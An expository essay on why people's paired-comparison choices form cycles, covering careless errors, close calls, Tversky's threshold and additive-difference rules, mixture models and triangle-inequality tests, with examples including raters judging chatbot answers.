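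Transitivity in this study reflects agreement between people rather than the consistency of individual raters. Hui and Berberich collected at least three judgements for each pair and combined them by majority vote, using the workers' accuracy on test questions to break any deadlock. The same worker rarely judged all three pairs in a triple. The figure for ties may be low partly because people differ in how big a difference they need to see before they stop calling two pages equivalent.

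Hui and Berberich found support for this. They measured agreement among workers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.50 for forced choices and 0.25 when ties were allowed. When they merged "A is better" and "B is better" into a single "not tied" category, it fell to 0.07, which means the workers barely agreed on what counted as a tie.

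Pooling also inflates the 96%. If three workers each make careless errors on 10% of pairs, independently, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%, and cycles fall from 9% of triples to 2.7%. On a pair where all three are guessing, the majority is still equally likely to go either way. So a majority vote removes many careless errors but doesn't make close calls any more consistent. The study had already removed some careless errors by excluding workers who scored under 70% on the test questions.

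Even so, 96% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the workers had guessed on every pair of pages with the same grade and made no mistakes on the others. Only 12 of the 220 triples for each query have all three pages in one grade, and a quarter of those, or three, would be cycles. Almost 99% of the triples would then be transitive, even though more than a quarter of the choices were guesses. The workers actually produced about eight cycles per query.

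When forced to choose between pages of equal grade, the workers chose one side 47% of the time and the other 53%. The study placed the pages on either side at random, so workers with firm preferences would also have split almost evenly, and the split isn't evidence of guessing.

For single raters, Hui and Berberich cite a study by Carterette and colleagues in which six trained judges made forced choices between documents. On average, 99% of a judge's triples were transitive, and no judge fell below 98%. If errors were equally likely on every pair, that corresponds to errors on only 1 or 2% of pairs. Yet the judges agreed on only about three-quarters of pairs. Random errors frequent enough to explain that much disagreement would have produced far more cycles, so the judges probably ranked the documents differently, each in a fairly consistent way. A rater who disagrees with others is therefore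 not necessarily careless.

### Where inconsistent choices fall

We need many choices from the same person to see whether that person's inconsistent choices occur mostly in close calls. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, collected such choices from students at Colorado State University. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, reanalysed the data from 327 of those students.

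Each student made 155 hypothetical choices in random order, comparing each of ten goods with every other good and with each of 11 sums of money from $1 to $700. The goods included a restaurant meal, a $500 airline certificate, a wildlife refuge and easier parking on campus.

Peterson and Brown's method ranks a student's options by how many comparisons each one won, and flags any choice of a lower-ranked option over a higher-ranked one. In simulations, about 72% of the flagged choices were errors. The method flagged 3,688 of the students' choices, about 7% of the total, or an average of 11 per student.

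Flagged choices gathered on close pairs. Kingsley fitted a model to predict them, and its coefficients imply that, halfway through the session, a choice between two options one win apart had about a 23% chance of a flag. At five wins apart the chance was 5%, and at ten wins apart 0.3%. (These figures are for choices that didn't involve a public good such as the wildlife refuge, which were slightly more prone to inconsistency.)

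Some of this pattern is built into the method. Each flagged choice gave a win to the lower option and took one from the higher, so the recorded gap is two wins smaller than if the choice had gone the other way. But that can't explain a decline that continues out to gaps of ten wins. If the students had made careless errors at the same rate on every pair, many more of the flagged choices would have had wide gaps.

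Response times also suggest close calls rather than inattention. Slower choices were more likely to be inconsistent, even after allowing for the gap between the options. A rater who clicks through without reading should make errors quickly, while one torn between two options will take longer. This is supporting evidence at best, because a distracted rater can also be slow.

Inconsistency was also highest early in the session and then fell. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, likewise found that people became faster and more consistent as they went on. They suggest that people start with imprecise preferences and refine them through practice. If boredom had been the main cause of the errors, we would expect inconsistency to rise during the session. This does happen in other tasks. Kingsley mentions a study by Savage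 and Waldman in which the error in people's answers grew over a web survey but stayed constant in a postal one.

After the 155 choices, the experimenters repeated every flagged choice and ten unflagged ones per student without announcing it. The students reversed 61% of the flagged choices and 9% of the others.

It's easy to work out roughly what each explanation predicts:

- If the flagged choices were coin flips, the students should have switched on half of them.
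- If they were slips by people who usually get such pairs right, the students should have switched on almost all the real errors and on few of the choices that the method had flagged by mistake. With 72% of the flags correct, that comes to a little under 70%.
- If they were settled preferences, the students should have switched on few of them.

The observed 61% lies between the first two predictions and would fit a mixture of close calls and slips. It would be hard to explain if most of the flagged choices were settled preferences. Peterson and Brown concluded that their data supported transitivity.

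Kingsley also reports that students were less likely to switch a flagged choice when the gap was wide, the reverse of what he expected. That would count against any explanation based on error. However, the published coefficients imply that students switched at most about half of flagged choices, but they actually switched 61%, so there may be a mistake in how the model was coded or reported.

### Telling the two apart

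Some of the variation in cycles comes from the raters. Hendel (1977), in *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, gave 634 high school and college students three sets of 190 comparisons, about jobs, partners and food. The number of cycles depended on differences between the students, although some sets also produced more cycles than others. The students could have differed in carelessness or in how strong their preferences were. A student who likes most foods about equally faces more close calls than one with strong tastes, and would produce more cycles from the same list even while paying full attention.

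More careful thought doesn't reliably reduce cycles. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports, from five experiments on product choices, that people who relied more on their emotional reactions were more consistent. A rater who deliberates over each pair may weigh the two options a little differently each time.

Carelessness causes errors on easy and hard pairs alike, while close calls cause them mostly on hard pairs, so we can tell the two apart by where the errors fall. We can't tell from a cycle alone which of its three choices was wrong, so we need another way to identify the easy pairs. We can compare how often each item won in the rater's own comparisons, or look at other raters' choices, though this rater may simply have different tastes. The most direct way is to add pairs with an obvious answer.

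Obvious pairs also give a rough measure of attention. If a rater chooses at random whenever their attention lapses, and otherwise always gets the obvious pairs right, they will get about half of the obvious pairs wrong during lapses. Getting 5% of obvious pairs wrong then suggests that their attention lapsed about 10% of the time.

Checking raters on obvious pairs works less well for those who skim. Someone who reads only the first line of each answer may still spot a terrible one, and so pass the obvious pairs but make more errors on the rest. In the Bradley–Terry model, skimming shrinks all the gaps between items. Halving a gap of one unit raises the share of cycles from 13% to 21%, just as a harder set of items would. To detect skimming, we would need to know how well the same rater does on similar pairs when reading carefully.

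Each of the 30 sessions in Birnbaum's experiment included two pairs in which one option was obviously better. In one pair, a gamble paid $10, $9 or $8 with equal chances, and the alternative paid $8 for certain. Two of the 24 participants chose the worse option in these pairs about half the time, and when a pair was repeated, they made the same choice only about half the time. Birnbaum reasonably left them out of his main analysis, since random clicking would produce both results.

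Five other participants failed the obvious pairs more than half the time, and two of them failed every one. Those two gave the same answer to repeated questions 99% of the time, so they can't have been clicking at random. All five consistently preferred the gamble with the narrower range of prizes, and they seem to have applied that rule even when it meant taking $8 over a gamble that would pay at least $8.

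## How weighing several criteria produces cycles

A careful rater who makes no errors can still produce a cycle if the deciding criterion changes from pair to pair. Psychologists and economists have described several rules that have this effect, and each would seem sensible to the person using it.

### The threshold rule

The best-known of these rules, called a lexicographic semiorder, comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Someone who follows it cares mainly about one criterion but ignores small differences on it. For example, a rater might choose the more accurate of two chatbot answers if they differ in accuracy by more than some threshold, and otherwise choose the clearer one.

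Let *e* be the threshold (it has nothing to do with the error rate *e* used earlier), and suppose three answers have these values:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2*e* | 6*e* |
| B | 3*e* | 4*e* |
| C | 4*e* | 2*e* |

If *e* is one point on a ten-point scale, answer A scores 2 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. A and B differ by one point on accuracy, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the rater picks A for its clarity. The rater picks B over C for the same reason. But A and C differ by two points on accuracy, so the rater picks C for its accuracy.

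Tversky's example is an employer who thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. When two candidates' scores differ by less than three points, the employer hires the more experienced one. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, defend the rule with the example of a house buyer. Price may be the buyer's main concern, but hardly anyone would turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars. But small differences add up, so two gaps that are each reasonable for a rater to ignore may together be too large to ignore.

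The rule produces a cycle only if the threshold falls in the right range. With a threshold below one point, the rater in the example would decide every pair by accuracy, and with a threshold of two points or more, every pair by clarity. Either way the choices would be consistent. The criteria also have to conflict. If the more accurate answer is always the clearer one too, the rater will choose it every time.

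*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) explains that with more answers, the threshold also determines how many cycles there are and which triples they involve. If there are five answers in a row, each one step more accurate and one step less clear than the last, a threshold of one step makes 3 of the 10 triples circular, a threshold of two steps makes 5, and a threshold of three steps makes 3 again.

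A rater who follows the two-step version perfectly produces five cycles, the most that five items can have, and so has a coefficient of consistence of 0, well below the average for coin flips.

### Choosing the answer that wins on most criteria

Another simple rule is to count the criteria on which each answer is better, and pick the one that wins on most of them. Suppose a rater judges three answers as follows:

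| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 7 |

If A beats B on clarity and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on accuracy and completeness, a rater who prefers whichever option wins on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with criteria in place of voters.

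The mathematician Kenneth May tested the idea on students. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect cycles when people's preferences rest on numerous criteria. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes the experiment. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and without the option of a tie. The partners' rankings formed a loop:

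- Intelligence: x, then y, then z
- Beauty: y, then z, then x
- Wealth: z, then x, then y

Seventeen of the students (27%) produced a cycle, and all 17 chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May attributed this to their picking whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

The number of cycles is unremarkable, since 62 coin-flippers would produce about 15 or 16, but all of them ran in the direction May predicted. If the students had made errors at the same rate on every pair, at most 4 in 27 of them, or about nine students, should have produced that cycle, and some others should have produced its opposite. As we saw earlier, unequal error rates can make one direction much more common than the other, so errors could explain the result only if the students went wrong much more often on some pairs than on others. We can't rule that out without repeated judgements of the same pairs.

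According to Moscati, some later authors blamed the cycles on the lack of a tie option. This doesn't explain the direction of the cycles very well, because students guessing between equally attractive partners should have produced cycles in both directions.

The sociologist Arnold Rose, by contrast, attributed the cycles in a 1957 study to carelessness and to forced choices between crimes that students found equally serious. Moscati reports that Rose had 74 students judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, then repeat the task two months later. Rose counted 341 cycles in the first round and 336 in the second, but over 90% of those in the first round didn't recur. Those that did recur involved crimes that the student had ranked close together beforehand.

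Both studies can be right. Rose didn't choose crimes whose qualities formed a loop, and if each of the 341 was a circular triad, they made up only about 1.6% of all the students' triples. May was looking for the conditions under which transitivity fails, and designed the partners for that purpose. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, a later experiment with repeated choices between potential partners, transitive models accounted for the data better overall than models that allow cycles, so May's result doesn't mean that cycles are normal when people choose partners.

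Gambles can have the same structure as May's partners. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, gives an example with three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Gamble | Best prize | Middle prize | Worst prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | $40 | $30 |
| B | $70 | $60 | $20 |
| C | $90 | $50 | $10 |

A has a higher prize than B in two of the three columns, B has a higher prize than C in two, and C has a higher prize than A in two. All three gambles pay $50 on average. Even someone who ignores the columns and cares only about coming out ahead would have a reason to cycle, because if two people play A and B separately, A pays more than B five times in nine. The same is true of B against C, and of C against A.

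Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. Birnbaum's experiment with 22 people, described earlier, used their design.

### Adding up the differences

A rater using the threshold rule ignores accuracy on some pairs and clarity on others, and a rater who counts criteria ignores how big each difference is. Tversky proved that even a rater who weighs all of this information can produce cycles.

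In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two items one criterion at a time. Let $u_i(x)$ be the value of item *x* on criterion *i*. The person takes the difference between the items on each criterion, applies a function $\phi_i$ that says how much a difference of that size matters, and adds up the results:

$$x \succ y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0.$$

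Each $\phi_i$ is continuous and increasing, so a bigger advantage counts for more. An advantage for one item counts as much as the corresponding disadvantage for the other, so $\phi_i(-\delta) = -\phi_i(\delta)$.

Consider a rater who thinks big differences matter disproportionately, and so squares each difference while keeping its sign. Applied to the three answers above, with scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness, this gives:

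| Comparison | Differences | Plain sum | Sum after squaring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −2, +1, +1 | 0 | −4 + 1 + 1 = −2 | B |
| B minus C | +1, +1, −2 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 | C |
| C minus A | +1, −2, +1 | 0 | 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 | A |

This rater prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B, which is a cycle. The rater who counts criteria has the reverse cycle, though both give each answer the same scores.

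The plain sums are all zero because each answer's scores add up to 18, but the cycle doesn't depend on that exact tie. If we raise B's accuracy from 7 to 7.2, B has the highest total, but the rater who squares the differences still prefers C to B.

Tversky's theorem gives the conditions under which such a rater is guaranteed to be transitive:

- With three or more criteria, every function must be linear, so that $\phi_i(\delta) = t_i\delta$ for some positive number $t_i$.
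- With two criteria, the functions must be the same apart from a change of unit, so that $\phi_1(\delta) = \phi_2(t\delta)$ for some positive *t*.
- With one criterion, the rater is always transitive.

We can see why three criteria are so restrictive by taking the case where all three have the same function $\phi$. If an answer gains *a* points on accuracy and loses *a* points on completeness, the gain and the loss cancel, so the rater finds the new answer exactly as good as the old one. If the new answer then gains *b* points on clarity and loses another *b* on completeness, these changes cancel too.

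A transitive rater must therefore find the final answer exactly as good as the original. Compared directly with the original, it has gained *a* on accuracy and *b* on clarity, and lost *a* + *b* on completeness. For these to cancel, we need

$$\phi(a) + \phi(b) = \phi(a + b)$$

for all *a* and *b*. The only continuous functions with this property are linear ones.

With only two criteria and the same function for both, the rater picks whichever item has the larger advantage. Any increasing function, such as squaring, preserves which advantage is larger, so it gives the same choices as a linear one.

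The theorem means that a rater with a nonlinear function will cycle on some possible set of answers, not on every set. Tversky notes that an experimenter who doesn't know the functions might find these cycles very hard to locate. A rater whose rule can produce cycles could work for months without meeting three answers that produce one.

The two simpler rules are extreme versions of this model. Counting criteria treats every advantage as +1 and every disadvantage as −1, whatever its size. In the threshold rule, the function for accuracy is zero until the difference in accuracy passes the threshold, then jumps high enough to outweigh any difference in clarity.

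### Why scoring each answer separately can't produce a cycle

If all the functions are linear, we can rearrange the sum:

$$\sum_i t_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) = \sum_i t_i u_i(x) - \sum_i t_i u_i(y).$$

The right-hand side is a total score for *x* minus a total score for *y*. A rater with linear functions therefore makes the same choices as one who scores each answer separately and picks the higher score, and those choices can't form a cycle. Tversky points out that avoiding cycles doesn't require adding. A rater could multiply accuracy by clarity, or give zero to any answer with a factual error, and still be transitive, as long as each answer's score stays the same whichever answer it is compared with.

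A nonlinear rater has no such score, because the value of B's two extra points of accuracy, relative to one extra point, depends on the other answer.

It may seem strange that anyone would choose this way, when scoring is so much tidier. Tversky gives several reasons why comparing items criterion by criterion is easier:

- The two values are in the same units. Judging which of two candidates is more intelligent is simpler than judging the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability.
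- If one item is slightly better on everything, the comparison makes this obvious, while two separate overall scores might hide it.
- Differences of about the same size can cancel out, leaving less to think about. Someone choosing between two houses might decide that style and location balance, and then ask only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

Tversky also expected the presentation to matter, though he didn't test this. Voters are more likely to form an overall view of each political candidate if each gives a speech on all the issues, and more likely to compare candidates issue by issue if they take turns speaking on one issue at a time. By the same reasoning, raters who see two answers side by side with a list of criteria are probably more likely to cycle than raters who score one answer at a time.

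### Tversky's experiments

In 1969 Tversky listed seven studies, including May's, that had looked for stable cycles in people's preferences. He said that none had found a significant violation of what is now called weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a person who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time.

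Tversky thought earlier researchers had been unlikely to find cycles because they had no theory for choosing items. They had also tended to test many items a few times each. As the number of items grows, the largest possible share of circular triads falls towards a quarter, the share that coin flips produce, so even a maximally cyclic person becomes hard to tell from someone choosing at random. Tversky instead used a few items, chosen with the threshold rule in mind, and repeated each pair many times.

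The first experiment used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. A difference of 1/24 was therefore hard to see, while a difference of 25 cents was obvious. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were adjacent, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

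Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a screening session, where they judged the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. Tversky invited back the eight who mostly preferred the bigger prize on at least three of the neighbouring pairs and the better chance on the extreme pair. They returned once a week for five weeks and judged all ten pairs four times per session, so each student made 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to stop them from remembering their answers.

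Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them, though later statisticians disputed that count. The test rejected the threshold rule for only one of the eight.

In neighbouring pairs, the first student chose the gamble with the bigger prize 75% to 85% of the time, but chose a over e only 3 times out of 20. The student's more frequent choice in each pair exactly matches the two-step threshold rule. Together, these choices contain five cycles, the most possible.

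The number of people who chose this way depended on the gambles. Tversky tested 36 other students on three sets of gambles in a single session. Thirteen of them passed the screening test on the original set. Only six did when the gaps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and eight did when the gaps in the prizes were 10 cents instead of 25.

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between applicants to a college. A chart showed each applicant's percentile rank for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, and applicants with more ability always ranked lower on the other two qualities. In a screening session, the students judged all 45 pairs of ten applicants. Fifteen passed because they usually chose on the other two qualities when the applicants were close in ability, and on ability when they were far apart. Tversky used these choices to estimate how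 large a difference in ability each student ignored, and built new sets of five applicants based on the estimates. About two weeks later, the fifteen students judged every pair in their new set three times.

| | Share of triples that were intransitive |
|---|---|
| Observed | 30.7% |
| Expected under weak stochastic transitivity | 19.9% |
| Expected under the threshold rule | 30.2% |

Even transitive preferences would produce some cycles because, with only three choices per pair, chance will sometimes put the wrong item ahead. The observed share of cycles was significantly higher than the share expected under transitivity, and very close to the threshold rule's prediction. It was also higher than the 25% expected from coin flips.

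The instructions may have helped produce the cycles. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor, that the other qualities had some value too, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. This comes close to describing the threshold rule, so the experiment is good evidence that people can produce cycles by following such a rule, but weaker evidence that they would have come up with it themselves.

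### What the screening allows us to infer

Tversky tested only people who had already shown signs of the predicted pattern in a screening. This did not guarantee that they would violate transitivity consistently, because the main experiments used fresh choices, and a student who had passed the screening by luck had no reason to keep producing cycles. Tversky argued that selecting people by an independent test is irrelevant to whether any given person consistently violates transitivity.

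Luck can't explain the number who passed, either. Someone flipping coins would pass the gambling test about 16% of the time, so we would expect about three of the 18 students to pass, but eight did. On the college applicant test, a coin-flipper would pass about 4% of the time, which would be one or two of the 36 students, but 15 passed.

But we can't use these results to estimate how common cycles are, because the students were screened. "Six out of eight" describes a selected group, and the ten students who failed the gambling test never took part in the main experiment. Some of them might have produced cycles of another kind. Tversky also chose the items to bring out cycles, and he wrote that the experiments did not address whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

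The screening also limits what we can infer from the results about the rule the students were using. It selected people who favour one criterion when the gap is small and another when it is large. People using the threshold rule fit this pattern, but so do people who weigh both criteria on every pair and gradually shift from favouring one to favouring the other as the gap grows.

### Ignoring differences or weighing them

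To try to separate these two possibilities, Birnbaum's 2010 experiments on gambles included a test of whether small changes combine. Suppose that improving either of two features alone doesn't change someone's choice. Under a threshold rule, improving both shouldn't change it either, because the person looks at one feature at a time and each difference is too small to be decisive. Birnbaum found that for most people the improvements did combine, and that few individuals' choices were compatible with any threshold rule. This isn't evidence for cycles, however, because the most common pattern matched a transitive model, one that gives each gamble a single value.

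In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the people whose preferences do cycle. They reanalysed Tversky's gambling experiment and four later replications. Of the 116 participants, 26 had only taken part in a screening session, which left 90 with usable data.

They compared two models. Both depend only on how many steps apart two gambles are, from one step for neighbours to four steps for a and e. In the threshold model, a person has one probability of choosing the bigger prize up to some number of steps, and a different probability beyond it. In the simplified additive difference model, the probability changes a little with each step. If *d* is the number of steps, the formula is

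$$P(\text{bigger prize}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_0 + a_1 d)}},$$

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are numbers estimated for each person. The person's majority choices contain cycles if the probability crosses one half somewhere between one step and four.

The two models can predict exactly the same cycles, so counting cycles can't show which is right. The difference is in how the probabilities change. For Tversky's first student, the estimates published by Ranyard and colleagues imply the following chances of choosing the bigger prize:

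| Steps apart | Observed | Additive difference model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

The student's choices shifted gradually, as we would expect from someone weighing the prize against the chance of winning.

Most of the others who cycled were similar. Ranyard and colleagues compared the models using Bayes factors, which reward a model for fitting the data but penalise it for being flexible enough to fit almost anything. The best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity for 41 of the 90 people. Among these 41, the evidence favoured the additive difference model for 31 and the threshold model for 4, and was inconclusive for 6. For 26 of the 41, no mixture of transitive orders could produce the estimated probabilities.

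These figures help answer the question that Tversky's screening left open. Three of the replications tested everyone who took part, and 31 of their 77 participants were among the 41. The share ranged from 4 out of 18 in one study to 16 out of 30 in another. All of these studies used versions of Tversky's gambles, so we should expect lower rates with items not chosen to produce cycles.

A person's tendency to cycle also seems fairly stable. Ranyard and colleagues used people's choices in one set of comparisons, such as a screening session, to predict who would violate transitivity in another. Of the 29 people they expected to violate it, 20 did, compared with only 5 of the 31 they didn't expect to.

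It is still uncertain whether these people were weighing both criteria. The threshold model assumes that a person's threshold stays fixed. If someone instead ignored gaps of up to one step on some days and up to three on others, their averaged choices would also shift gradually from one criterion to the other. Recordings of people thinking aloud could help, but there is little such evidence so far. Ranyard and colleagues mention one participant in a 1977 replication who was clearly trading one criterion off against the other, and who explained that the drop in the chance of winning "does not correspond to the increase in payoff". They also caution that they built their simplified model for this one task, and don't claim that it will work elsewhere.

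## Cycles from preferences that change between comparisons

A rater can have a consistent ranking at every moment and still record a cycle if the ranking changes between comparisons. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places on campus. He eventually notices that she has picked the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30.

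Jim begins to doubt that she is rational. But she has simply been picking whichever place is closer to the room where she teaches, and she teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Order of places, nearest first |
|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

The alumni centre is closer than the library on two days out of three, and the other two pairs also split two days to one. Distances from a single starting point can't form a cycle, so her preferences are transitive every day. The three days correspond to the three voters in Condorcet's paradox. A mixture is a set of transitive orders like hers, each of which applies for some share of the time.

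If Jim had offered all three pairs on the same day, he would have seen a ranking every time. If he had offered each pair on a day picked at random, he would have seen a cycle a third of the time, more often than if she had chosen by flipping coins.

A rater's preferences can change in the same way. Suppose a rater judges chatbot answers by accuracy for one hour and by tone for the next. Answer A is the most accurate and C the least, but C has the best tone and A the worst. If the rater compares A with B and B with C in the first hour, and A with C in the second, they will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

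If each comparison is equally likely to fall in either hour and the two orders are exact opposites, a quarter of the triples are cycles, the same as for coin flips, even though the rater has judged every pair carefully. All three comparisons fall in the same hour a quarter of the time, and then there is no cycle. Otherwise, one comparison falls in a different hour from the other two, and there is a cycle only if that comparison is between the top item and the bottom one, which has a one in three chance.

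### Weak stochastic transitivity

When someone has judged the same pairs many times, an obvious way to test for transitivity is to check whether their majority choices on the pairs are transitive. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity, and it is the one Tversky tested.

This is a sensible test for a person who has one fixed order and makes errors less than half the time, because the majority choice on each pair is then the true preference. It doesn't work for mixtures, as Jim's adviser shows. She never holds a cyclic preference, but she violates the condition because her majority choices form a cycle.

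Some mixtures of preferences still produce transitive majority choices. Suppose a rater scores each answer by a weighted sum of accuracy and tone, and the weights change over time. As the weight moves from accuracy towards tone, the rater's preference on any pair changes at most once. The majority choice on every pair is therefore the one the rater would make at the median weighting, and those choices all come from a single order. So a rater who only shifts the balance between two criteria can record many cycles in one pass through the items, but the majority choices over many passes will be transitive, apart from exact ties. Majority cycles arise only from more complicated mixtures, like the adviser's.

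### The triangle inequality

Mixtures can't produce every set of choice probabilities, which gives us another way to test for them. In a mixture, *P*(*xy*), the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, is the total probability of all the orders that put *x* above *y*.

Take any one of these orders and give it a point if *x* is above *y*, a point if *y* is above *z*, and minus one point if *x* is above *z*. If the order earns both of the first two points, then *x* must also be above *z*, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it earns only one of them or neither, the total is at most 1 anyway. Since no order scores more than 1, the average over all the orders, weighted by how often the person uses each, can't exceed 1 either. That average is

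$$P(xy) + P(yz) - P(xz) \le 1.$$

This is the triangle inequality. Jim's adviser satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Jim considers switching to the adviser of another student, Bob. Bob's adviser picked the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices look more reasonable and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they violate the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If each of the first two preferences is absent at most 10% of the time, both are present at least 80% of the time. A transitive person prefers the alumni centre to the coffee shop on all those occasions, so no mixture of orders can bring that figure down to 70%.

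Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, write the condition in a form that follows the cycle round:

$$1 \le P(xy) + P(yz) + P(zx) \le 2.$$

Any transitive order agrees with either one or two of these three preferences, so the average must lie between 1 and 2.

Five items have ten triples and therefore 20 triangle inequalities. With up to five items, satisfying all the inequalities also guarantees that some mixture of orders would produce exactly those probabilities. With more items, the probabilities must meet further conditions to come from a mixture. Three probabilities picked at random for a triple would satisfy the triangle inequality two-thirds of the time and weak stochastic transitivity three-quarters of the time, so the triangle inequality is the stricter test.

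### Testing the old data again

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, where he had reported five. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Tversky's test relied on a standard distribution that doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. Someone who is indifferent between all the items chooses each item in a pair with probability one half, which only just satisfies the inequalities, so the observed proportions will often violate them by chance. With three items and an odd number of choices per pair, such a person's majority choices form a cycle a quarter of the time.

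Iverson later co-wrote a Bayesian reanalysis that supported Tversky's conclusion after all. But Regenwetter and colleagues point out that it left out mixtures, which can violate weak stochastic transitivity even when none of the preferences in them are cyclic. They tested the triangle inequalities instead, using a newer statistical method designed for inequalities.

They began with 107 sets of group data from earlier studies, including May's. Twelve sets fell outside what a mixture allows, only four of them significantly. A test at the 5% level could produce about five false alarms in 107 tries, so four significant violations are not evidence against mixtures. The result isn't evidence about individuals either, since different people in a group can hold different transitive orders.

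For individuals, they reanalysed the data from Tversky's eight students and ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates at the University of Illinois. The undergraduates chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair within each of three sets of five: Tversky's gambles with prizes updated for inflation, gambles with equal average payouts, and gambles with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals.

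| Data | People | Satisfied every inequality | Violated some, not significantly | Violated significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's students | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Illinois, Tversky's gambles | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Illinois, equal payouts | 18 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Illinois, prizes other than cash | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

They concluded that the evidence for cyclic preferences was weak. The clearest exception was another study they reanalysed, in which 4 of 12 grey jays significantly violated the inequalities.

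A non-significant result does not show that a person's preferences are transitive. For example, the majority choices of Tversky's first student contained as many cycles as possible, and the student violated six of the 20 inequalities. On average, the student chose the bigger prize 65% of the time when gambles were two steps apart and 15% of the time when they were four steps apart, which gives 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.15 = 1.15. With only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce violations of that size (*p* = 0.34). Ranyard and colleagues combined the evidence from pairs the same distance apart and did find people whose estimated probabilities no mixture could produce.

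Both significant violations at Illinois came from the same person. Two false alarms in 54 tests would be unremarkable, but they would be unlikely to both fall on one participant, so this person's choices probably departed from a mixture.

The test result also has little relation to the number of cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues checked each participant's choices in each of 20 rounds, which gave 200 triples per set of gambles. The two sets of choices that failed the test contained 29 and 46 cycles. Another participant produced 55, slightly more than we would expect from coin flips, without violating the inequalities significantly. Someone who flips a coin every time chooses each option in a pair with probability one half, which satisfies all the inequalities, so passing the test doesn't show that a rater was paying attention.

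### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but argued that no test based only on how often a person chose each item can settle the question. Two numerical examples from Birnbaum's later work show how the triangle inequality can go wrong in either direction:

| True preferences | *P*(XY) | *P*(YZ) | *P*(ZX) | Sum | Result |
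|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X, Y, Z, with errors on 10%, 10% and 30% of choices | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 | Fails |
| One cycle a third of the time, its reverse a third, and X, Y, Z a third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Passes |

The first person, whose one-sided cycles were discussed earlier, always has transitive preferences but fails the test because the mixture model doesn't allow for errors. Bob's adviser had exactly the same proportions, and may have had one fixed order and made a few mistakes.

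The second person holds a cyclic preference two-thirds of the time but still passes. One cycle contributes 3 to the sum and its reverse contributes 0, so the two average 1.5, which is between 1 and 2. This person also satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

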